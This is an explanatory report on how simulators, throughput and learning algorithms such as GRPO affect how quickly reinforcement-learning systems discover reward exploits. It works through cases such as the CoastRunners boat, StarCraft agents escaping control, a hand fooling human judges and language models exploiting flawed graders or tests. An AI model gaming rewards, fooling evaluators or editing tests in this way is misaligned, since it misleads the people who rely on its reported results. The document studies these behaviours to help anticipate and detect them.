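# How simulated training environments affect the speed at which learning systems discover unintended behaviours

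## Trials, exploits and the meaning of discovery speed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. Engineers use the method to train robots to walk, programs to play video games, and language models to solve mathematics and coding problems. Sometimes a system earns its reward without doing the task its designers intended, because the score or the environment contains a flaw. How soon this happens depends in part on whether the system trains in the physical world or in a simulator, a program that imitates the setting of the task.

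### Learning by trial and error

In the standard setup, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, which usually assigns a probability to each possible action instead of naming a single one (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the formal definition). The same policy can therefore act differently in the same situation.

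A trial is one complete attempt at the task, from reset to final reward. Researchers also call it an episode or, for language models, a rollout. A walking robot's trial might last twenty seconds and end in a fall, and a language model's might be one answer to one question. After each batch of trials, the learning algorithm updates the policy, which completes one training step. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. Each training step used 32 problems with eight answers to each, or 256 trials, so a run of 300 steps took 76,800 trials. Each update made the answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely.

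The eight answers must differ for the algorithm to have anything to choose between. Exploration means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best, and early in training it can be very crude. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced a platform for training agents on games and websites, describes agents that "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" while they learn to repeat actions that led to reward.

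The algorithm can only strengthen a behaviour that the policy has already produced and that has already earned reward, and its updates do not distinguish intended behaviour from unwanted behaviour. When researchers write that a system "discovered" a loophole, they may mean only that the policy produced the behaviour, earned reward for it, and then produced it more often.

### Specification gaming and where the flaw can lie

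*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In reinforcement learning it is also called reward hacking, and an exploit is a particular behaviour of this kind. The paper counts the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the reward formula, so a flaw can be in any of these.

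The reward function itself may reward the wrong behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A perfect simulator would not have prevented this, because the error was in the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from over 100 researchers' work, reports a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which can regenerate their shields. The trained agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again, when they could have destroyed the units.

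When the flaw is in the simulator, the reward may describe the goal well enough, but the simulated world permits something the designers believed impossible. One simulated robot, trained to walk, instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on boxes. Flaws can also lie outside the physics. In other StarCraft experiments, the agents left the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program, a competent player, then took over their units, and the rewards went up.

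Finally, the person, test program or language model that decides whether a trial succeeded can be wrong. In an early experiment with human judges, a simulated hand that had to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so people watching from that one angle thought it had grasped the object. A test program can reward code that does not do what it should if it runs only the tests visible to the model, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out. Lyu and colleagues examined a small language model trained to grade mathematics answers and found that it accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of the problems.

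It isn't always clear which of these categories a behaviour belongs to. Dharna and colleagues use only two classes, flawed rewards and flawed environments, and count the hovering hand as a reward flaw. They also acknowledge that the class can depend on how the problem is fixed. The StarCraft designers dealt with the runaway units by changing how the software handled the boundary. If they had instead subtracted reward when units left, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw.

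The three-way split is still useful for questions of speed. A bad reward formula still applies when the task moves from the simulator to a real robot, where the policy may take far longer to find the exploit. A bug in simulated physics has no counterpart on the real robot. A judge's mistakes are often intermittent, so the policy may have to attempt an exploit several times before it is rewarded once.

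### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a case involving CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. A human player understands that the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game's score, however, rises when the boat hits targets along the route, and it does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track the informal goal well enough, and they included the game in an internal set of racing tasks with the score as the reward.

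The trained boat circled widely in an isolated lagoon without finishing the race, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

OpenAI did not publish the stages by which the policy learned this behaviour, but the learning rule suggests a likely path. Early in training, roughly random steering occasionally hits a target, and the updates favour steering that leads to targets. A boat that happens to turn back in the lagoon hits the same targets again and earns more in that trial than one that sails on and hits each of the next targets once, so turning back becomes more common. The full manoeuvre can develop this way over many trials,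 without having to appear complete in any one of them.

The flaw here is in the reward function, but the game's layout also contributed. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had not included a lagoon. Nobody could have found the exploit by reading the scoring rule alone.

CoastRunners provides little evidence about speed, though, because the post on the boat doesn't report how many trials or hours came before the circling. OpenAI trained the boat through Universe, a platform whose environments "could only run in real time", according to OpenAI's later *Retro Contest* (2018). Experience could still build up faster than for a single player, because Universe could run dozens of copies of a game at once.

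A more recent version of the race shows how widely discovery speed can vary. Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid puzzles, including a boat race, that hide a performance score from the agent so that researchers can compare the reward it earned with how well it did the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested existing language models on the race without training them on it. In one attempt, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells for reward after 36 moves. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps. A language model can evidently have a tendency towards an exploit before any training on the task, in which case it does not need millions of random trials to find it.

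### First occurrence, onset and takeover

"Discovery" can refer to different moments in a training run. The first occurrence is the first trial in which the policy produces the exploit and receives reward for it. One such trial among thousands may barely change the policy. Onset is the first training step at which the exploit's share of trials passes a stated threshold. Takeover is the point at which the exploit makes up most of the trials.

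These moments can be far apart. Lyu and colleagues planted known exploits in a model's training data at low rates, then trained the model against judges that accepted some of them. By the time an exploit passed their threshold for onset, the model had already been rewarded for between 234 and 804 answers that used it. In a run with no planted exploits, five exploitative answers appeared in 76,800 trials, and no onset followed.

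Researchers use "onset" for different events, so published figures need to be compared with care. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first training step at which at least half of the trials contain the exploit, which this report calls takeover. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold, which requires a gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, together with visible shortcut behaviour. The same run could have an early onset by one definition and a late one by the other.

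None of this shows when a person notices the behaviour. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was going as planned. The team did not learn that the units were running away until it looked at their behaviour.

### Four clocks

Measuring discovery speed also requires choosing a unit of time. The options include trials, training steps, simulated time (the time that passes inside the simulated world) and wall-clock time. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper on a widely used set of training environments, noted that learning time can be measured in multiple ways, of which counting trials is a simple one. Simulated time has no obvious meaning for a language model that answers mathematics questions.

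Discovery speed can differ widely depending on the clock used to measure it. Suppose three teams each train a robot to walk with the same flawed reward function, and each trial lasts 18 seconds of walking.

- Run A uses a fast, simple simulator. Each training step takes 4,000 trials and 12 seconds of real time. Onset comes at step 50.
- Run B uses a slower and more detailed simulator. Each training step takes 100 trials and 18 seconds of real time. Onset comes at step 200.
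- Run C learns exactly as run B does, but on one physical robot, which somebody needs 18 seconds to stand up again after each trial.

| Clock at onset | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 200,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Training steps | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Walking time, simulated or real | 1,000 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Wall-clock time | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 200 hours |

Run B reaches the exploit in a tenth as many trials as run A but takes six times as long in wall-clock time. Which run was faster depends on whether speed is measured in trials or wall-clock time. Runs B and C are equal on every line except the last, where C's simulator is 200 times faster (the figure for C excludes the time for updates).

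Real training runs show reversals of this kind, at least for intended tasks. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. One of them, PPO, generally needed more interaction with the simulator than the other two, but with many simulations running in parallel it often reached competitive performance in less wall-clock time. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), 200 million frames of simulated experience took roughly 22 minutes with one algorithm and 12 hours with another. Neither study timed exploits, but exploits are learned like any other behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the two measures of speed to agree better for them.

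The best measure of discovery speed depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding how often to look at recordings of a run needs wall-clock time. Someone comparing two reward functions is better off counting trials or training steps, because faster hardware alone does not change those counts.

### What a simulator changes

A simulator can alter the speed of discovery in five ways, and they do not all act on the same clock.

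- It supplies more trials per hour. Simulators can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, as in the robot training that *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes, so the wall-clock time to an exploit can shrink even if the number of trials stays the same.
- It makes failure cheap. Trials on a real robot cost physical time, wear and resets, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, whereas a simulated robot can fall over all day, and its policy can try strange movements that nobody would risk on hardware.
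- It can reset exactly. If every trial starts from the same state, an exploit that depends on a precise position or moment will work again in the next trial and go on collecting reward; random variation in the starting state weakens this effect.
- It adds flaws of its own. Every simplification in the simulated world is a possible exploit that the physical task does not contain, and with more exploits available the first of them is likely to turn up sooner.
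- It reduces human inspection per trial. Somebody stands beside the robot in run C and sees every fall, but nobody can watch 200,000 trials in ten minutes, and an exploit in run A could go from first occurrence to takeover before anyone opened a recording.

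## How many trials a simulator gives, compared with real time

An engineer can estimate how many trials a setup will produce in a day before any training starts. The estimate takes four numbers: how many copies of the task run at once (N), how fast each copy runs relative to real time (s), how long a trial lasts (T) and how long the reset between trials takes (R). T and R are both in seconds of task time. Since a day has 86,400 seconds:

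trials per day = N × s × 86,400 / (T + R)

On physical hardware, N is the number of robots and s is 1. A single robot running ten-second trials without pauses completes 8,640 trials a day. If 4,096 simulated copies of that robot run at real-time speed and reset instantly, they complete about 35.4 million a day. A rare exploit therefore has far more chances to appear in simulation, though the number of trials it needs also depends on the policy.

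Papers on simulation usually give throughput in environment steps per second. An environment step is one action by one copy of the robot, which is different from a training step. Dividing the throughput by the number of environment steps in a trial gives trials per second. If a robot receives 50 commands a second, a ten-second trial takes 500 environment steps, so a simulator running 50,000 environment steps per second completes 100 trials per second.

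T should be the average trial length, which can be well below the maximum. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* describes training in which a trial can last up to 20 seconds but ends as soon as the robot's torso touches the ground. An untrained robot falls quickly, so early trials are short. If all 4,096 simulated robots fell after one second, they would complete 354 million trials a day, but none would be long enough for an exploit that takes nine seconds to set up.

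A physical robot gains much less from short trials, because somebody has to pick it up after each one. If that takes 20 seconds, the robot can make 2,880 ten-second trials a day, or 4,114 one-second trials. The simulator therefore runs about 12,000 times as many trials as the robot when each lasts the full ten seconds, and about 86,000 times as many when the robot falls within a second.

### What lowers each figure

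Resetting real robots between trials is enough of a burden that researchers have tried to automate it. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites *Leave No Trace*, on learning to reset, and several other works on training without a person restoring the scene each time. Bird, Layzell and colleagues point out in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that physical robot tests also usually need constant supervision, while a computer program can run unattended. If the robot with 20-second resets runs only during a supervised eight-hour shift, its 2,880 trials a day fall to 960. Wear and repairs reduce the number further.

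A robot can still learn from a small number of trials. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* also cites *A Walk in the Park*, whose subtitle gives the time for learning to walk as 20 minutes. At most 120 ten-second trials fit into 20 minutes. A behaviour that takes so few trials to learn, whether intended or not, can therefore appear on a physical robot within an afternoon.

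When training in a simulator, updating the learning algorithm's policy is often the main task that takes time away from running trials. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, trained simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground on a single graphics processor (GPU), and policy updates took about 70% of the time. If simulation ran for at most 30% of the day, the 35.4 million trials in the example would fall to 10.6 million or fewer.

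Simulating cameras also reduces the number of trials. A policy that sees through a camera needs a rendered image for every copy of the robot, and rendering usually takes more computing than the physics. The framework paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) compares several kinds of simulated camera on one GPU. With the most realistic kind, the GPU ran out of memory beyond 48 cameras. Forty-eight copies running at real-time speed complete about 415,000 ten-second trials a day, which is closer to a large fleet of real robots than to the millions above. A less demanding method, which draws all the cameras' views into a single tiled image, scaled to several thousand copies with slightly less realism.

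Harder physics also slows the simulator down. On uneven ground, simulation speed was often the bottleneck in the 15-minute humanoid training. Some robots have legs with closed-loop linkages, which take more calculation per step to simulate stably.

Published training times can leave out start-up time. Bohlinger and Peters report that a policy learned to walk in 0.77 minutes on four GPUs, but this excludes start-up and compilation, which took 20 to 40 seconds with previously compiled programs and up to about three minutes without them. For a one-minute run, this can more than double the wall-clock time until the policy learns any given behaviour, including an exploit.

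### Measured throughput

Most of the increase in trials per day comes from running many copies of the simulation on a GPU, a chip that performs the same calculation on a lot of data at once. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared this with running MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, on a single core of an ordinary processor. Adding humanoids to the scene made MuJoCo take longer but reduced the simulation time per humanoid on the GPU.

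Isaac Gym, a framework from 2021, ran the simulation and the learning on the same GPU. That year, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using thousands of simulated copies on one workstation GPU (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground, and the policies then ran on the real robot. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which introduces a framework for this kind of training, reports that tasks that had once needed days on several machines took minutes or hours on a single GPU.

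Training times alone don't give the number of trials, but some papers report enough to calculate it. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) describes a run of 200 million environment steps with 8,192 copies that took about 56 minutes on one GPU, or roughly 59,500 steps per second. *Isaac Lab* reports throughput directly, and its figures include the time spent on policy updates. The table converts these measurements to trials of 500 environment steps, the length of the ten-second trial in the example. The first three rows are calculated for comparison, using 50 environment steps per second of task time.

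| Setup | Hardware | Copies | Environment steps per second | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot, 20-second resets, eight-hour day | One robot | 1 | 50 while moving | 960 |
| Physical robot, no pauses | One robot | 1 | 50 | 8,640 |
| Simulated robots at real-time speed | Not specified | 4,096 | 204,800 | 35.4 million |
| Humanoid walking (*Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion*) | One GPU | 8,192 | About 59,500 | 10.3 million |
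| Robot hand and arm lifting an object, no cameras (*Isaac Lab*) | Eight GPUs | 16,384 | Over 900,000 | Over 155 million |
| Robot arm opening a drawer, no cameras (*Isaac Lab*) | Eight GPUs | 16,384 | Over 1.6 million | Over 276 million |

Each simulated humanoid in the fourth row took about seven environment steps per second, or roughly 15% of real-time speed for a robot that receives 50 commands a second. The run produced millions of trials because it had 8,192 copies. Somebody watching a single copy could not have told how quickly the whole run was accumulating experience.

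Higher throughput doesn't guarantee faster learning. On one GPU, Bohlinger and Peters's method for walking, XSoma, collected fewer than half as many environment steps per second as FastSAC, the algorithm used for the 15-minute humanoid training, but reached the same performance target 3.8 times sooner because it needed only an eighth as many steps. A third algorithm, PPO, did not reach the target within an hour. An estimate of discovery speed based on one algorithm could therefore be wrong by a large factor for another.

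XSoma needs fewer trials partly because it also trains in a second, learned simulator. It trains a neural network to predict how the robot will move, then improves the policy on imagined sequences of about one second each. The network can produce steps about 65 times faster than the physics simulator. Because the imagined sequences start from recorded states and end so soon, they aren't complete trials, and the formula doesn't count them. They still change the policy, so counting only the trials in the physics simulator underestimates how much training such a policy has had. Errors in the learned simulator are also a further possible source of exploits.

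FastSAC gets more out of each trial than PPO because it stores past experience and uses it for several updates, whereas PPO discards it after use. A single rewarded occurrence of an exploit could therefore influence the policy more than once, which might shorten the time from first occurrence to onset. The humanoid experiments didn't test this.

Fast simulation also encourages repeated training. Engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find where the simulator differs from reality, correct the simulator and train again. With 15-minute runs, they could train up to 96 times a day. Each run starts with a new policy and perhaps a changed simulator, so an exploit that didn't appear in one run may appear in a later one, and the relevant number of trials is the total over all the runs.

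### Exploits found on physical hardware

Experiments with electronic circuits in the 1990s and early 2000s show that exploits also arise in training on hardware, so errors in simulators are not their only source. The experiments used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, tests each one, and makes the next generation by copying, combining and slightly altering the better ones. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method has no policy that acts and learns, but trials can be counted in the same way. Each test of a design is one trial, and the design's score, called its fitness, is the reward.

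Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tried to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a reprogrammable chip, on which a computer could set the connections between 100 small logic cells. The circuit had no clock or external components to time the signal. Each trial consisted of ten half-second tones in random order, and the score was the difference between the circuit's average output on the two frequencies. With a population of 50 and 5,000 generations, the experiment took 250,000 trials of five seconds each, or 14.5 days of testing, and the whole run lasted two to three weeks.

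The device that measured the output responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Because of this error, a useless circuit that passed its input straight to its output could earn a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. This was an exploit in the sense used here, and it occurred on a real chip. Thompson removed the advantage by weighting the two frequencies differently, and the weights he needed differ by only about 0.7%. He doesn't report how many trials the useless circuits took to appear.

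The finished circuit did its intended task, discriminating between the tones perfectly, but by means that no engineer had planned. It needed some cells that had no wired path to the output, perhaps because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations, or 5,000 trials, restored perfect performance and would have taken about seven hours. The circuit is better evidence that a search on hardware will use whatever physical effects the hardware provides than it is of specification gaming, although people often cite it as an early case of the latter.

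Layzell (1998) reports a clearer exploit in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. His board let a computer connect transistors through a grid of electronic switches, and the task was to produce a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. With a population of 50 again, the first stable prototype took about 2,000 generations, or up to 100,000 attempts, and reaching near-perfect scores took only about 50 more generations. The resulting circuit should have needed the board's 0-volt line to work, but it did not use it. Its current flowed to 0 volts through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to observe it, and the circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

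Layzell restarted the search several times from generation 2,040, and each time it reached near-perfect scores within about 50 generations. The search had used nearly all of its trials to find a circuit that scored reliably above zero. In a later experiment, he used an encoding that limited how many switches the search could close in each row of the grid. This search produced a first prototype after only 200 generations, and the final circuit did not depend on the oscilloscope. He also gave the search ten transistors instead of two, so the new encoding may not be the only reason for the tenfold difference. Even so, the number of trials before a discovery depends on how the search represents its options, on hardware as much as in simulation.

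*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a third case. The goal was to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces its own steady signal, from ten transistors. In preliminary experiments Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, but a random arrangement of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so the search had almost nothing to improve on. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced genuine oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

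Several flaws in the experiment helped the radio evolve. The reward for any strong output favoured amplifiers, and each test sampled the signal for only two milliseconds, during which a radio signal could look stable enough to pass. The radio waves came from the laboratory. A fitness score alone would not have exposed these circuits, which Bird and Layzell recognised when they looked at the output on an oscilloscope.

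The paper on the radio gives neither the population size nor the number of generations, so the number of trials before the discovery is unknown. The board took less than a millisecond to set up each circuit, which then settled for five milliseconds and was sampled for two. At about eight milliseconds per trial, one board could make up to 10.8 million trials a day if the computer added no delay, slightly more than the daily total for the 8,192 simulated humanoids in the table.

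Physical hardware is therefore not always slow. For circuits it can be faster than simulation because, as Layzell notes, modelling even a small part of semiconductor physics takes a great deal of computing. The circuit experiments also needed little human attention, and Thompson worked on another project while his ran. Trials would be much slower with a robot that falls over and has to be reset. At ten seconds per trial and 20 seconds per reset, Layzell's 100,000 attempts would take 35 days without a break. The circuit experiments show that physical hardware has exploitable flaws, but they are weak evidence of how soon a real robot would find one.

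### The same flaw in simulation and on hardware

To measure how a simulator affects the speed of discovery, a researcher would run the same search for the same exploit in simulation and on hardware, then compare how many trials and hours each took to find it. Thompson, Layzell, and Bird and Layzell ran their searches only on hardware, so their work does not provide this comparison. They used any simulator they had to examine circuits that already existed.

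Those checks suggest when a comparison would make sense. Bird and Layzell describe a follow-up in simulation to Layzell's work on the oscilloscope. A circuit that relied on the oscilloscope also worked in a circuit simulator that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor. The genuine oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the board, so some other property of the real circuit must have mattered. One of the physical oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

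However many trials the simulator provided, a search inside it could have found the oscilloscope exploit only if somebody had included the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell argue more broadly that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer specified, while a physical device can respond to anything in the room. This is persuasive about radio waves and soldering irons, but less so about exploits in general, because a programmer can specify every rule in a simulator and still not know what the rules permit together. In simulated hide-and-seek, for example, the agents could surf on boxes, which nobody had intended.

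The comparison is therefore meaningful only for a flaw that both settings share, such as an error in the reward formula. For such a flaw, the throughput formula gives a rough conversion. If an exploit reaches onset after a million ten-second trials, the 4,096 simulated robots would get there in about 41 minutes, while one physical robot with 20-second resets would need 347 days. This assumes that onset takes the same number of trials in both settings, which may well be wrong. A real robot wears out and changes over a year of falls, and engineers may forbid violent movements that a simulated robot can try. Few teams would train one robot for a year, so they would probably never see the exploit emerge on hardware. They could still see it on the robot's first day if its policy came from the simulator.

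## From an exploit's first occurrence to its takeover

To predict when an exploit will appear, an engineer needs to know how many trials a setup runs per day and how likely the policy is to produce the exploit in a single trial. How quickly the exploit spreads after its first occurrence depends on the learning algorithm and on what else in the batch earned reward.

### Waiting for the first occurrence

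Suppose every trial has the same probability, p, of containing the exploit and earning reward for it. Then p is the propensity multiplied by the acceptance rate. If the policy attempts the exploit in one trial out of 1,000 and the judge accepts half of the attempts, p is 1 in 2,000.

A single trial fails to produce a rewarded exploit with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, n of them in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

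chance of at least one occurrence in n trials = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Let W be the average number of trials up to and including the exploit's first occurrence. The policy must run at least one trial. With probability 1 − p, the exploit doesn't occur in that trial and the wait starts again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial therefore takes a million trials on average to first occur.

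If an exploit has probability p of occurring in each trial, the chance that it has occurred after 1/p trials is only about 63%. For 95% certainty, the chance that it has not occurred in n trials, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so 95% certainty requires about 3/p trials.

The table applies this to an exploit with a probability of one in a million and trials of ten seconds. The robot runs continuously, and the simulated copies run in real time.

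| Chance of at least one occurrence | Trials | One robot | 4,096 simulated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105,000 | 12 days | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 693,000 | 80 days | 28 minutes |
| 63% (after the mean wait) | 1 million | 116 days | 41 minutes |
| 95% | 3 million | 347 days | 2 hours |
| 99% | 4.6 million | 533 days | 3 hours |

If somebody needed 20 seconds to reset the robot after each trial, 95% certainty would take nearly three years.

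The table also shows how much luck matters. Of 20 identical simulated runs, about two would produce the exploit within the first four minutes, and one would still not have produced it after two hours. If an exploit appears an hour earlier in one run than in another, the two setups may not differ at all.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that p stays the same. This is roughly true within a single training step but usually not over a whole run.

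Sometimes p rises as the policy improves at the intended task. For example, a simulated robot has to learn to run before it can exploit a bug that appears only at running speed. In other cases p falls before the exploit has ever occurred. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen to rare correct answers. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so an update that makes the rewarded answers in a batch more likely has to make other answers less likely, including correct ones that weren't in the batch. In the paper's simulation, a policy chose among 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action grew in every version, but in many versions it became concentrated on a small part of the 10,000. The algorithm treats an exploit that fools the judge like any other correct answer, so training can reduce its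 probability in the same way.

A group of sampled answers can often change the policy without containing a given exploit. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a prompt, where on average 50% of its answers earn reward and 1% use the exploit. By Plyusov and colleagues' formula, about 92% of such groups change the policy without containing the exploit.

When p, the chance that a trial produces the exploit, changes during training, the expected number of occurrences is the sum of p over all trials, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−sum). Suppose p starts at one in a million and halves every 500,000 trials. The sum then never exceeds 1, so the chance that the exploit ever occurs stays below about 63%, even if the simulator runs forever. A faster simulator would approach this limit sooner but would not raise it.

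An exploit may also require several rare actions in sequence. Three independent actions with a probability of 1% each occur together in one trial in a million. If the exploit needs a fourth, that becomes one in 100 million, and the 4,096 simulated copies would take more than eight days, instead of two hours, to have a 95% chance of finding it. The actions are rarely independent, though. A language model that has opened a test file is probably more likely to edit it than one that hasn't, so the probability of the whole sequence is the product of each action's probability given the ones before it.

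Partial rewards shorten the wait much more. If each of the three actions earns some reward by itself, the policy can learn them one after another. Each action takes about 100 trials to first occur, or 300 in total, plus the time needed to make each one common. The CoastRunners boat's exploit and Bird and Layzell's radio circuits probably developed this way.

Finally, p can be practically zero until the policy learns something else. A model that can't write working code can't overwrite the program that tests its code, however many trials it gets. (A neural network gives nearly every output some probability, but one in 10^20 is no different from zero here.) *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a skill of this kind as a learned precursor to reward hacking. Before visibly exploiting a flawed reward, a model trained on it learns to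 assess whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the reward will accept it. For an exploit that depends on such a skill, the count of trials should start when the model acquires the skill, because the exploit's absence before then is no evidence that it is rare.

Language models are usually trained on groups of trials that share a prompt, which complicates the estimate further. Suppose an exploit works on one prompt in 100 and the policy always uses it there. The average p is 1%, so the formula gives a 7.7% chance that a group of eight trials contains the exploit. The true chance is 1%, because the exploit appears in either all eight trials or none. With the most common learning algorithm for these models, a group in which all eight trials use the exploit has no effect on the policy.

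### How GRPO strengthens a rewarded trial

That algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

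If one trial in a group of eight uses an exploit and earns a reward of 1 while the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The exploit's advantage is then (1 − 0.125) / 0.35, or about 2.5. If five of the other trials had also earned a reward of 1, the mean would be 0.75, the standard deviation about 0.46 and the exploit's advantage only about 0.5.

| Rewarded trials out of eight | Advantage of each rewarded trial | Advantage of each other trial |
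|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, as does the worked example in Hugging Face's online course. The population standard deviation gives slightly larger values, such as 2.65 when only one trial is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) uses the population version and gives a general formula for pass/fail rewards. If a share s of the answers earns reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), which grows as rewarded answers become rarer.

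The advantage depends on how many trials in the group earned reward, honestly or not. On a problem that the policy can't solve honestly, an exploit is likely to be the only rewarded trial, and its advantage is the full 2.5. On an easier problem with five honest solutions in the group, the exploit gets 0.5, the same as each of them. If the other seven trials all succeed, its advantage is zero. Exploits should therefore spread fastest from the hardest problems in the training set.

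Such problems are not unusual. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses 215,608 mathematics problems that the language model Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4% of them. If it trained on these problems with a flawed judge, nearly all the reward on that 4% would at first come from exploits.

A system learns nothing from a group in which every trial earns the same reward, because no trial differs from the mean. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of the groups in their problem set would have this problem if each group had eight trials. The share can be far higher for a rare exploit. If the exploit has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each trial and nothing else earns reward, 99.2% of eight-trial groups contain no rewarded trial.

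An exploit spreads slowly at first because few groups contain it. As it becomes more common, more groups contain it and more updates favour it, so its growth speeds up, then slows again once most groups consist entirely of exploits. Bay and Yearick show that the size of the update from one group is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of trials and k the number that earned reward. The value is 0.33 for one rewarded trial in eight and 0.5 for four in eight. A lone exploit has the largest advantage a single trial can have, but its group changes the policy less than an evenly divided group does.

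In the paper's simplest case, one adjustable number sets the probability of success on a prompt. The formula implies that while a behaviour is rare, its probability grows at a rate proportional to the square of that probability. Halving the starting probability therefore roughly doubles the time to takeover. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers that affect many prompts at once, so this is only a rough guide.

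### When an exploit competes with honest solutions

Mroueh proves that GRPO makes a model more likely to earn reward than it was at the start, provided that the initial probability isn't zero. The proof is for an idealised version of GRPO in which every update finds the best possible policy, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model. It covers reward from exploits and honest solutions alike, so it isn't enough by itself to establish that an exploit will take over.

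The proof suggests that an exploit often won't take over. In the idealised version, each update multiplies the original probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor. If the original model solves a problem honestly in 10% of trials and exploits the judge in 0.1%, honest solutions remain 100 times as common as the exploit, which never exceeds about 1% of trials. The exploit can take over on such a prompt only if it earns a higher reward than an honest solution or the judge accepts it more reliably.

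Real training is less orderly. With only eight trials in a group, chance determines which rewarded answers each update strengthens, and the simulation by Plyusov and colleagues shows that some of the other rewarded answers can lose most of their probability. A rare exploit would usually be among those that lose probability, but one that happened to appear early and often could displace honest solutions. A language model also generalises between prompts, so if it learns on hard problems that a trick earns reward, it may start using the trick on problems it could have solved without it.

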